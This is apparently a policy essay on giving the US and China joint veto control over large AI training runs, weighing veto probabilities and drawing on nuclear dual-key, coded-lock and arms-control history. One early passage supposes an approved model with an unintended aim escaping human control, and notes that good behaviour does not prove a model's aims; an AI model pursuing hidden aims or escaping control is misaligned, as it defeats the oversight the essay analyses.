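Four of the five assumptions come closest to being true just before a large training run begins. There are no new weights to steal, the new model is not yet running, nobody depends on it, and starting the run is a fairly distinct event. That is a good reason to put the lock at this point, although it is also when the two governments know least about what they are approving.

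### When both governments approve in good faith

Suppose that American and Chinese experts study a proposed training run, find nothing wrong with it, and approve it. The model turns out to have an aim that nobody intended, and it escapes human control. No one has broken the agreement or bypassed the lock. A two-key lock prevents either government from going ahead without the other's approval, and here both approved.

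Joint control therefore can't guarantee safety from misaligned AI, however well the keys work. Better tests might detect misalignment, but Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capability as lacking scientific rigour and often inaccurate. Nor is a model's good behaviour proof of its aims. A third or fourth key would help little if its holder relied on the same test results.

A shared lock can still make such a mistake less likely by reducing haste. A government that fears losing a race has a reason to skip a month of safety tests. If its rival cannot start the next training run without its consent, it risks falling behind much less by waiting. The second holder is also unusually motivated to look for faults, since it would gain nothing from trusting the first. This benefit shrinks if either side suspects the other of training in secret, because the race then continues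 outside the lock.

The lock can also reduce the danger of misuse, because either government would refuse a system that it recognized as a weapon against itself. It would have less reason to refuse one meant for use against a third country, or for watching the other government's own citizens. The lock therefore protects the two governments best, and protects others only as far as one of the governments cares about them.

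### How much does a second key help?

The benefit of a second key depends on the two holders' judgement. Suppose that someone submits a dangerous run for approval, and that each holder would wrongly approve it with probability 0.1. If their errors are independent, the chance that both approve is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, which is a tenth of the risk with one key.

Holders who rely on the same tests tend to make the same mistakes. Correlation measures this tendency, from 0 when the errors are unrelated to 1 when the two holders always err together. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both approve the dangerous run is 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5 per cent. With a correlation of 1, it is 10 per cent, the same as with a single key.

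The lock also blocks runs that should go ahead. If each holder independently refuses a safe run with probability 0.2, both approve only 64 per cent of safe runs, and the lock blocks the other 36 per cent. The table compares the possible rules using the same invented error rates.

| Who has to approve | Dangerous runs that go ahead | Safe runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One holder alone | 10% | 20% |
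| Both, with independent errors | 1% | 36% |
| Both, with correlation 0.5 | 5.5% | 28% |
| Either one, with independent errors | 19% | 4% |

The same arithmetic applies to shutdown. If each holder has a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous fault in a running system, a rule that requires both to order a stop fails 36 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for a rule that lets either order it.

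Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, used this kind of calculation to compare ways of organizing an economy. If each reviewer approves a project with probability *p*, the chance of acceptance is *p*² when both must approve and *p*(2 − *p*) when either may. They show that a second review is worthwhile if rejecting the project is the better bet when the two reviewers disagree. With the error rates above, independent reviewers disagree about 32 per cent of safe runs and 18 per cent of dangerous ones. If half of all proposed runs were dangerous, the second key would be worth having if a dangerous run did at least about 1.8 times as much harm as a safe run did good. If only one run in a hundred were dangerous, the harm would have to be about 176 times as great. A run that might end human control could plausibly meet that test, but most ordinary training runs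 would not, which is an argument for requiring two keys only for the largest.

Adding more holders blocks more dangerous runs, but also more safe ones. With three independent holders, only 0.1 per cent of dangerous runs would get through, but 49 per cent of safe ones would be blocked. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, treat the size of a committee and the number of members who must agree as choices that depend on this trade-off and on the cost of each evaluation.

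These figures cover only runs that someone submits for approval. Suppose there is also an independent 20 per cent chance of a dangerous project outside the lock. The chance that neither danger occurs is 0.945 × 0.8, or about 76 per cent, so the total risk is about 24 per cent. With a single key it would be 28 per cent, and with two infallible holders it would still be 20 per cent. Halving the outside risk to 10 per cent would reduce the total to about 15 per cent, a larger improvement than the two holders could achieve through any amount of care. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so this is not a forecast. But a good lock on declared projects does little for overall safety if undeclared ones are likely.

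The calculation also assumes that both holders are trying to get the answer right. Sah and Stiglitz deliberately left out incentives to isolate honest mistakes, but governments have other reasons for saying no.

### The veto as a bargaining weapon

A government may refuse a run that it believes to be safe because it wants something in return. Aarne and Petrie see this as part of the purpose of a mutual veto, since a state that had fallen behind could use it to make the leader slow down or share its technology. They expect the threat of a veto to matter more than its use. Without such assurance, the lagging state might be tempted to use force while it still had a military advantage.

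The two vetoes need not be equally valuable. A state with a dozen runs awaiting approval loses more from deadlock than a state with none, so the leader risks more under the arrangement and the laggard stands to gain more. A state could demand a share of the technology in return for its signature, or something unrelated such as lower tariffs. Sastry and colleagues write that shared control makes it harder for a lone actor to impose a large risk on everyone else, but can also concentrate enormous power in each party that holds a veto. They add that vetoes have sometimes blocked progress towards the goals they were designed to serve.

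The threat becomes much greater if the veto covers chips already in use. Aarne and Petrie write that when every chip needs a new signature to keep working, any approver can "hold the entire system hostage". In the worst case, a government that has secretly freed its own chips from the lock could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign. It could also block changes to the rules while the others remained bound by them. Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility of such a disadvantage could make such an agreement unacceptable to many important states.

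Their remedy is to let some of the approvers extend the current rules while negotiations continue. If one signature is enough for an extension, no government can shut down the system alone. But a government could then agree to stricter rules in public and secretly sign an extension of the old ones for its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but with three approvers, two could combine against the third. With only two approvers, a majority means both, so Washington and Beijing would have to choose between a rule that lets either keep the chips running and one that lets either switch them off.

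The two states might reduce the stakes by limiting the veto to chips used for AI research and development. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips serving ordinary users could then run under fixed rules that no longer required a fresh signature. A refusal would delay the next generation of AI without shutting down the current one. It would also be a weaker threat, so the lagging state would gain less by threatening it. The arrangement works only if the chips serving ordinary users cannot be used for AI research.

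The two governments could also require reasons for a refusal. The American order to Anthropic shows why a company might want this. According to Perez, the government pointed to a way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding, and Anthropic disputed that the weakness justified the order. No higher authority could decide whether a sovereign state's reasons were good enough, but having to give them would make it harder to pass off a trade dispute as a safety concern, unless the refusing government said its evidence was secret.

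## Nuclear history: how allies shared control of weapons

The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 was the first to share control of nuclear weapons, two years before anyone had one. In it, the United States and Britain promised not to use the weapons without each other's consent. *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a history of how NATO planned to decide on nuclear use, recounts that American officials told the British they meant to bomb Japan, and the British did not object. An objection might not have changed anything, since the bombs, aircraft and crews were all American.

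The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the Quebec agreement by preventing Washington from sharing responsibility for decisions on nuclear use. According to the National Security Archive, a senior Canadian official told his prime minister in January 1951 that the Act ruled out even a commitment to consult another government. Congress had undone a president's promise with ordinary legislation. An AI agreement that rested only on two leaders' word would run the same risk.

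Britain spent years trying to get the promise back. In November 1950 Truman told reporters that he was actively considering the use of nuclear weapons in Korea, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington the following week. Truman promised to consult him before any atomic strike, except in response to an attack on American soil. But he refused to put this in writing, saying that it would not make a man's word any better. Truman and his advisers later tried to withdraw even the spoken promise, but the British refused to alter their record of the meeting. When Eisenhower took office in 1953 he declined to renew it, partly because he and his secretary of state feared that other NATO governments would hear of it and ask for a veto too.

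The US government would promise no more than the "joint decision" on British bases. In June 1958 the two governments secretly agreed how this would work. If there was time, the president and the prime minister would confer by telephone. If radar showed an attack coming, commanders could send their bombers towards a specified line, which the crews could not cross without definite orders. This let the two governments delay the irreversible decision to attack without leaving the bombers to be destroyed on the ground.

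### The keys to Thor and Jupiter

Two-key missiles were meant to make both countries' consent a physical requirement for launch. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, NATO agreed that the United States would station intermediate-range missiles in Europe. Britain received Thor missiles, and Italy and Turkey received Jupiters. According to Ramey's *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, the host country owned the missiles and the United States owned the thermonuclear warheads. Each side held a key, and a normal launch required both.

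A State Department official who toured allied bases in April 1962 described the Jupiter sites in *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962). Three missiles stood upright at each site, aimed and with their warheads attached, so that crews could launch them within fifteen minutes. Soldiers of the host country guarded the gate and the missiles. An American officer sat in the launch van and wore three keys, one for each missile. Without them, the crew could not fuel the missiles or prepare them for firing. A second key, for firing, lay in a safe. Censors have blacked out who knew the combination, but it was presumably an officer of the host country. He could open the safe only after receiving an authenticated order from NATO's military headquarters.

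Either officer could therefore prevent a normal launch by doing nothing, but the two sides did not have equal control. The Americans could not reach their own warheads unless the host's crew operated the equipment that lowered the missile to the ground. Removing all the warheads from one of the host countries would have taken forty-five hours, even with enough cargo planes. The Americans could have stopped an unauthorized launch quickly by shooting holes in the missile or wrecking the launching equipment, but the warhead would have stayed where it was. Once the host's forces had removed the American officer, only the locks would have delayed them, and a determined crew could eventually have bypassed the locks. The official concluded that American custody of the Jupiter warheads was "essentially symbolic".

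The procedures seemed to him well designed to prevent unauthorized use, unless the host government deliberately planned to seize the missiles or local troops joined a revolt. Even rebels would have struggled to aim the missiles, because a special staff of American officers at NATO headquarters did the targeting calculations, and presumably nobody at the site knew how to enter a new target. So the arrangement protected well against a rogue individual but poorly against the host government, and a lock between two rival states would have to protect against governments.

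### Custody on paper and at the bases

Members of Congress had reached much the same conclusion more than a year earlier. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961), which oversaw nuclear matters for both houses, sent five members to inspect more than fifteen installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. In a letter to President Kennedy, the committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, called the system of custody "fictional" and warned of unauthorized use and accidental detonation.

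The gap had opened because the allies wanted weapons that were ready at once. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2023) explain in *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* that under NATO's 1957 agreement, warheads were to stay apart from missiles and aircraft until the United States released them. An ally could not use a nuclear weapon until an American brought it the warhead. The Defense Department described the arrangement to Congress the same way in 1958. But a missile that has to launch within fifteen minutes must already carry its warhead, and Ramey argued that once the military had joined the two, the United States had at most joint custody.

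Aircraft raised the same problem. At a German air base that the State Department official visited in 1962, aircraft stood armed and ready to take off in fifteen minutes. German guards controlled the area, and the American visitors needed permission from German commanders to enter. One American with a pistol and one German with a machine pistol stood beside each plane. A painted circle marked the no-lone zone, where the rule had originally called for two Americans to watch each other, but by then the German guard was watching the American.

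Nuclear artillery and short-range rockets were more secure, because their warheads stayed in separate storage areas. American soldiers guarded these areas and had orders to shoot if necessary to keep intruders out. At the Jupiter sites and air bases, Americans could generally use their pistols only to defend themselves. An American officer at one Jupiter base acknowledged that Americans controlled the storage bunkers, which rarely held a warhead, but not the launch sites, where the warheads were.

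The official concluded that "allied forces could easily help themselves to the mated weapons", meaning those already joined to an aircraft or missile. He knew of no effective American plan to prevent it, and thought a commander in a desperate battle would use everything he had. These are one man's impressions from a two-week tour, and he did not accuse any ally of planning a seizure. The congressmen had an interest in this conclusion, since they wanted tighter control and distrusted some of the host governments. Still, the official and the congressmen worked for different branches of government and found the same weakness.

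The diplomats who negotiated the agreements had little means of knowing how custody worked in practice. A State Department memorandum of February 1961 quotes a typical clause, under which custody of the weapons "will be the responsibility of the United States". The agreements did not specify how Americans were to exercise that custody. The Defense Department sent its technical arrangements with the allies to the State Department only at the end of January 1961, and NATO's supreme commander had objected when the diplomats tried to send their own inspectors. According to Ramey, Congress's Joint Committee learned officially of the two-key system only by asking, and the Pentagon kept the system classified as secret even after letting journalists photograph it at a Thor base.

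### From a second key to a coded lock

The findings led Kennedy to suspend further deployments to the allies and look for a better lock, Kristensen and colleagues write. Holifield told a hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that the physicist Harold Agnew, one of the committee's consultants, had suggested an electronic device on each weapon, with Americans holding the master control. The device would protect against the seizure of a weapon or what Holifield called a "Colonel's Revolt". The nuclear laboratories quickly developed the idea into the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that keeps a weapon unusable until someone enters the right code.

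A permissive action link (PAL) electronically restored the separation that the allies had given up for speed. The warhead could stay on the missile while the Americans withheld the code needed to arm it. A host that seized the weapon could not readily use it. But the lock strengthened the American veto over the host without giving the host any veto over the United States. It also did not help the Americans recover a captured weapon.

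The government resumed deployment before the locks were ready. At the *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* on 1 May 1962, officials told the committee that Kennedy had decided to start sending weapons to allied forces again. In September the committee was still discussing a request for $23.3 million to develop and produce the locks.

Congress and the military were much keener to lock the allies' weapons than their own. Holifield supported the links in Europe but saw no need for them on American ships, where they might cause delay. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to be sure a hastily installed lock would not leave American forces "disarmed, in effect". If an explosion destroyed a headquarters or cut its communications, commanders might have working weapons but no way to get the code. Any AI lock that needed regular permission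 from abroad would carry the same risk, because a broken connection would have the same effect as a refusal.

Users can also defeat a lock by making it too easy to open. Kristensen and colleagues cite Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear security, who wrote that PALs were easy to bypass for some fifteen years because it was an open secret that the code was eight zeros. By his account, the military activated them properly in 1977. If he was right, the people the locks were supposed to restrain had left them in place but made them mostly ineffective, and an inspector who checked only whether the locks were installed would have missed the problem.

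### Fifteen governments and one decision

Keys and codes could control who was able to fire a particular weapon, but NATO still had to settle whose agreement it needed before going to nuclear war. With fifteen members, this was a harder version of the two-key problem. If every member had to consent, any one of them could block the defence of the rest, but if a majority could decide, it might use a country's weapons or territory against that country's will.

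European governments worried that Washington might drag them into a nuclear war, or might veto the use of nuclear weapons and leave them undefended. A veto of their own would protect them only against the first. As Soviet missiles came within reach of American cities, the allies had growing reason to doubt that a president would risk those cities for theirs. Some proposed a nuclear force that did not depend on American permission.

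The best known of these schemes was the Multilateral Force, which the allies would have run jointly. It failed because nobody could agree what it should consist of, who would operate it or how it could override an American veto. The allies would gain little if the United States could still block the force's use, but if they could overrule Washington, the United States would be handing over weapons that might be used to start a war against its wishes. By the mid-1960s NATO had given up on shared hardware and turned to consultation.

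Other proposals tried to solve the problem with voting rules. In 1963 the strategist Klaus Knorr suggested that all fifteen members decide by consensus in peacetime and a group of five decide by majority in war. The three members of that group without nuclear weapons could then have outvoted the United States and Britain. General Lauris Norstad, NATO's former supreme commander, proposed a small council that would also vote by majority, but a dissenting member could withhold any nuclear forces it had not already committed to the alliance. In practice, this would have returned much of the veto to the weapons' owner. NATO's secretary general suggested weighted votes or a smaller group of decision-makers, and the United States rejected both.

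The Athens Guidelines of May 1962 set out when NATO allies would try to consult each other about using nuclear weapons, but included no procedure for reaching a decision. The allies accepted that a Soviet nuclear attack would leave very little opportunity to consult. They expected to consult if the Soviet Union launched a large conventional attack, but required prior consultation in NATO's council only for a more ambiguous attack.

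*No Annihilation Without Representation* argues that this vagueness was deliberate. A precise rule would have exposed the allies' disagreements and might have persuaded Moscow that NATO could not act. But the vagueness left people who would have had to carry out the decision unsure how it would be made. Some believed American commanders already had authority to fire if attacked, while the head of West Germany's armed forces thought the supreme commander needed the council's unanimous approval. At the American headquarters in Paris, the State Department official found some confusion even about the messages that would release the weapons.

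NATO's stated procedure for using nuclear weapons is still unclear. A 2022 NATO factsheet requires approval from the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group and authorization from both the American president and the British prime minister. Kristensen and colleagues cannot see why an American weapon would need the prime minister's authorization, and doubt that so much consultation would be practical in a war. NATO has managed without a clear procedure because no member has ever asked it to approve a nuclear strike. Two governments that had to approve AI training runs would probably face their first request within months, so they would need a clear procedure from the start.

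Not every ally wanted a say. In the 1950s some Danish officials feared that if voters knew Denmark could influence decisions about nuclear weapons, they would press the government to forbid them. West Germany wanted Washington to consult it but did not seek a veto, because a slow decision might let a war spread deep into German territory.

Italy at first had a dual key only for the Jupiter missiles, and asked to extend the arrangement to every nuclear weapon on its soil. American officials first offered a vague reference to NATO procedures, then agreed to the request. Even a formal right of this kind depended on what the soldiers at each base could physically do.

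In 1983, when American cruise missiles were about to arrive in Britain, ministers considered a dual key, which would have turned a "joint decision" into joint control. They rejected it because it would imply that they had lost confidence in the Americans. Lord Cledwyn was still pressing for a dual key the following year, after the government had decided not to ask for one. But the Americans planned to drive the missiles out of their bases to firing areas in the countryside, and they would need the host country's cooperation to do so. A US Senate report called this need for cooperation "an effective potential veto". Control of the roads therefore gave the hosts some power over the missiles' use, although the missiles could technically be fired from inside the base.

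### Safety technology for a rival

These arrangements all joined governments that expected to fight on the same side. The closest the United States has come to this with rivals is helping them with nuclear safety. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, including a 2024 study by Jeffrey Ding. Ding compared cases in which the United States cooperated on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and cases in which such cooperation failed. He found that the outcome depended a great deal on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other.

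The more complex a technology is, the more the helper and the recipient must reveal to share it. A government can advise a rival to put coded locks on its weapons while revealing very little. Helping to install the locks is much riskier, since the visiting engineers may learn how the rival's warheads work, and the rival may learn how to defeat the visitors' own locks. Ding concludes that sharing complex technologies requires close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, which rivals are least likely to have.

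Ding draws on this history to judge whether states could share "permissive action links for AI". The phrase could describe two arrangements. In the first, a state would put a coded lock on its own models and keep the code, which would protect the models from thieves and disobedient staff. A rival could sensibly encourage this, because each side benefits if the other's dangerous technology stays under control. In the second, joint control, each state would let its rival hold part of the code to its lock. Ding's cases are relevant to the first arrangement and to how much the two sides would have to reveal in building the second, but none of them involved giving a rival a veto.

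Moscow took an interest in who controlled American weapons in Europe. During negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, Washington assured it that the United States would never give up its veto over the launch of its own weapons. The Soviet Union thus had some reason to welcome an American lock on West German forces, although it held no key itself. But such assurances were hard to rely on. Around 1960, the United States had told the Soviet Union that it kept "exclusive custody" of the weapons it stored for NATO. After seeing the Jupiter sites, the State Department official wrote that this description was hard to justify. American diplomats had given the assurance before the Pentagon showed them the custody arrangements, so they may well have believed it. A rival would have needed to inspect the bases itself before relying on such a promise.

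The allied cases are fairly strong evidence that a formal requirement for consent does little to constrain a side that controls both the weapon and the territory where it is kept. Friendly governments argued over the veto for decades, and the more secure arrangements were those in which the ally lacked something it needed to use the weapon, such as the warhead or the code. Rivals could hardly expect to do better with a promise alone.

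It is much harder to infer whether rivals could make a real lock work. At the air bases, the Americans relied on German guards to keep intruders away, and the guards had good reason to do so. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre would depend for access and protection on the government whose cheating the inspector was there to detect. The United States also shared control of only part of its nuclear arsenal. It could still fight a nuclear war with bombers and submarines outside the arrangements, so it could tolerate a second key that let Britain or Italy block the use of shared weapons. Rival governments might likewise accept a shared lock on some of their data centres if they kept enough computing power outside it, but the lock would then give neither much protection from the other.

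## Nuclear history and comparative studies: how far arms control between rivals carries over

For decades Washington and Moscow negotiated over how many nuclear weapons each could have and how the other would check, though they never put a weapon under joint control. Supporters of an AI agreement draw on this history. Sceptics answer that AI is too different from a missile for us to learn much from it.

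### What Moscow refused in 1946

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the first and most ambitious American proposal for nuclear arms control. An international authority would control uranium from the mine onwards and have a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. If a state broke the rules, no member of the Security Council could veto its punishment. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would give up its arsenal once the controls were working.

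Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and set up controls afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. Baruch's order would have required Moscow to open its territory and abandon its own bomb project while Washington still had bombs. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Hatz reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that Moscow saw Baruch's plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and by Zaidi and Dafoe, who also blame the failure on worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics.

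Both disputes would probably return in negotiations over AI. Baruch wanted to remove the veto because a guilty state could use it to escape punishment. The Soviet Union expected to lose most votes at the UN and needed the veto for protection. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a council that acts by consensus, which is closer to the Soviet position. Boudreaux and colleagues warn that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. If the leading AI state proposed to freeze development, it would have to overcome the same suspicion Baruch faced.

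### Limits that satellites could check

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to banning all nuclear tests. As Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative*, they then differed only on the number of on-site inspections a year. Washington wanted seven, and Moscow would accept no more than three. They never agreed on a number, and in August they and Britain instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the others' territory. Underground tests, which could be mistaken for earthquakes when measured from a distance, continued.

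The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) also produced limits that needed no inspectors. In 1972 the two superpowers agreed to a treaty restricting missile defences and to a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles. Each side checked the other's compliance with its own satellites and other instruments, known as national technical means. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's instruments or hide what they were meant to observe.

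Negotiators could use satellites to count silos and submarines but not the warheads on each missile, so they limited launchers. Both countries then put more warheads on each missile, and their arsenals kept growing without breaking the agreement. A cap on AI chips could fail in the same way, since better algorithms get more out of each chip. SALT II, which the two leaders signed in 1979, partly fixed the problem with a counting rule. If either side had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile. The US Senate never approved the treaty, though both governments largely kept to its limits for several years.

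Satellites did reveal one serious violation in 1983, when the United States found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the missile-defence treaty did not allow one. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space and did not admit the violation until 1989.

### Inspectors at the missile bases

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A complete ban is easier to check than a limit, because finding a single banned missile proves a violation. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. Inspectors watched the destruction, and some lived outside a missile factory in the other country to check what left it.

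*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how treaty inspectors distinguished the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The inspectors measured the neutrons that the warheads emitted. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so the readings differed, and the inspectors could tell the missiles apart without examining the warheads themselves.

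The START treaty of 1991 and New START of 2010 allowed inspections of long-range missiles, the core of both arsenals. Each government declared the number, type and location of its weapons, and the other checked the declarations with satellites and visits, as Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. New START allowed up to eighteen visits a year, when inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads.

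Baker finds no known major failure in these inspection systems and at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, all of which the other side detected. That is a good record, although it would not include violations that nobody discovered. Detection did not always restore compliance. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so the evidence came from American intelligence. Russia denied the charge and kept the missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

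New START lasted a few years longer, but inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals. China never joined SALT, the INF Treaty or START, so an American-Chinese agreement on AI would have no earlier arms inspections between the two countries to build on.

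### Safeguards for everyone else

The superpowers found it easier to agree on limits for other countries. In the 1960s, US defense secretary Robert McNamara expected that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973, among them Sweden, Japan and Australia. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how Washington and Moscow formed a tacit partnership to prevent this spread. Serious negotiations began in 1965 and led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The treaty let five nuclear powers keep their weapons, but they promised to pursue disarmament. The other members renounced nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

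The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons are keeping their promise not to build them. Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, check the layout of each plant and install surveillance equipment. How often they check depends on how quickly the material could be made into a bomb. The agency aims to check fresh plutonium and highly enriched uranium about once a month, but low-enriched uranium about once a year.

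The early inspection system was weak because it concentrated on declared sites. In the 1980s Iraq passed inspections while running a secret weapons programme, and inspectors learned how far it had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991. A new voluntary agreement, the Additional Protocol, then gave the IAEA much more freedom to investigate undeclared sites, often on tips from national intelligence agencies. Baker knows of no major failure where the Protocol applies. Under the older rules inspectors repeatedly missed secret facilities, although in every such case the state gave up its programme or was exposed before it had built a weapon.

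Inspections do not always stop a weapons programme, even when they find a problem. In 1992, International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's plutonium declarations. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) still calls the IAEA's safeguards extraordinarily successful, with Iraq as the exception, and credits them with helping to reverse every violation they found except North Korea's.

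An essay in Foreign Affairs in September 2026, which Minval published in Russian translation, gives inspectors less of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs because of the cost. Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons. President Kennedy had predicted 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade, and more than sixty years later there are nine, but nobody can say how many there would have been without the treaty. The inspectors had a superpower's threats and promises behind them, and no comparable outside power could put pressure on both Washington and Beijing.

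The NPT remains in force, but its 2026 review conference ended without consensus, as the previous two had in 2015 and 2022. Any one member can block the final document.

### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but provided no inspectors. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

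After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an organization with tens of thousands of employees that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

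Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969, but had no way to prove this under the convention. Inspections might not have settled the matter, because research into defences against a disease can look much like work on a weapon. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement, arguing that it would endanger secrets without catching determined cheats.

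Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), argue that American companies would obey an AI agreement because the law would require it, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this with Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control. Biological weapons would be a better example for them, because the worst known Soviet cheating was on the biological weapons ban, which had no inspections. If they are right about China's intentions, that is a stronger reason to refuse an AI agreement without strong inspections than to refuse one with them.

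### What the verified treaties had in common

The superpower treaties that included inspections covered large objects that each side could count. Governments owned those objects and could order their own forces to comply. Neither side could break out of the limits quickly, and by the 1970s neither was far ahead.

Because nuclear breakout was slow, inspectors could miss some violations without serious harm. Each superpower had thousands of warheads, so hiding a hundred missiles would not have protected either side from retaliation. Paul Nitze, one of President Reagan's arms negotiators, considered verification good enough if it would reveal a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, similarly advises against worst-case thinking when verifying limits on AI. That advice is sensible as long as a small violation gives only a small advantage.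 But if a short lead in AI could become permanent, a hidden data centre would matter much more than a hidden missile.

Parity mattered because a country that is far ahead gives up more by accepting equal limits. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the United States at first tried to lock in its nuclear advantage, and the era of arms control began only after most of that advantage was gone. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that even the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. They doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement on AI before sharing a view of what a stable balance would look like.

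How close the United States and China are in AI depends on the measure. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, writes in Foreign Affairs that American firms control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10 per cent. The two countries' best models are much closer, if Scher and colleagues are right that China could catch up about six months into an American pause in development. Equal limits on future training runs might suit both countries, while equal stocks of chips would require the United States to give up most of its lead.

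A few treaties cannot prove that all four conditions are necessary. The NPT, for example, has lasted more than half a century even though it made an inequality permanent and its inspectors visit commercial power stations. None of these treaties required a government to get its rival's consent before using, moving or building a permitted weapon. They are precedents for agreed limits and inspection, the second and third rungs of the ladder of cooperation. The Baruch Plan, which failed, would have gone further.

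### Nuclear weapons and AI compared

Critics of the nuclear analogy list many differences. Seven of them bear most directly on arms control:

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trackable material** | Bomb-grade uranium and plutonium are scarce | Chips have many ordinary uses, and people smuggle them | The best chips are scarce too, and frontier training needs thousands of them in large data centres |
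| **Copying** | Every new warhead needs more material | Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them | Training a new model, or running many copies, still takes chips |
| **Ownership** | States own the weapons | Private companies build most models | Inspectors already visit commercial nuclear plants |
| **Civilian value** | Most power reactors do not need bomb-grade fuel | One model can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes | Limits can depend on the size of a training run |
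| **Speed of change** | Decades | Months | States can start with a limited inspection system and expand it |
| **Visible threshold** | A state either has a bomb or does not | Capability rises gradually | SALT and START limited quantities, which have no natural threshold either |
| **Shared disaster** | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | No mass deaths so far | Hiroshima did not produce a treaty for many years |

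**Trackable material.** In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Horowitz and Kahn make the fullest case that AI has no equivalent of uranium. They describe the non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. Chips come closest to meeting that condition. Nvidia dominates the design of the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan dominates their production, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Supporters of chip controls think this supply chain is concentrated enough to regulate. Horowitz and Kahn reply that smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China despite strict controls, and that Chinese companies may in time learn to make their own.

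This objection is stronger against a cartel than against a treaty between two countries that already have chips. SALT depended on counting Soviet launchers, not on keeping uranium from the Soviet Union. Washington and Beijing could likewise limit training runs without controlling each other's chip supply, if each could find out how many chips the other had and what they were being used for. Smuggling would still matter because smuggled chips would be missing from the official count.

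Chips are in one respect easier to account for than nuclear material, because they are separate objects that a manufacturer can number. Uranium and plutonium pass through some plants as powder or liquid, and a little sticks to the equipment, so the accounts never balance exactly. Baker outlines a system in which inspectors would look for chips on their way to undeclared places, for secret data centres, and for tampering with chips at known sites. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think the differences between the two technologies outweigh the similarities, but they accept that both need finite physical inputs. They write that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for building AI models. The case for controlling chips also depends partly on how much of that power either country could hide.

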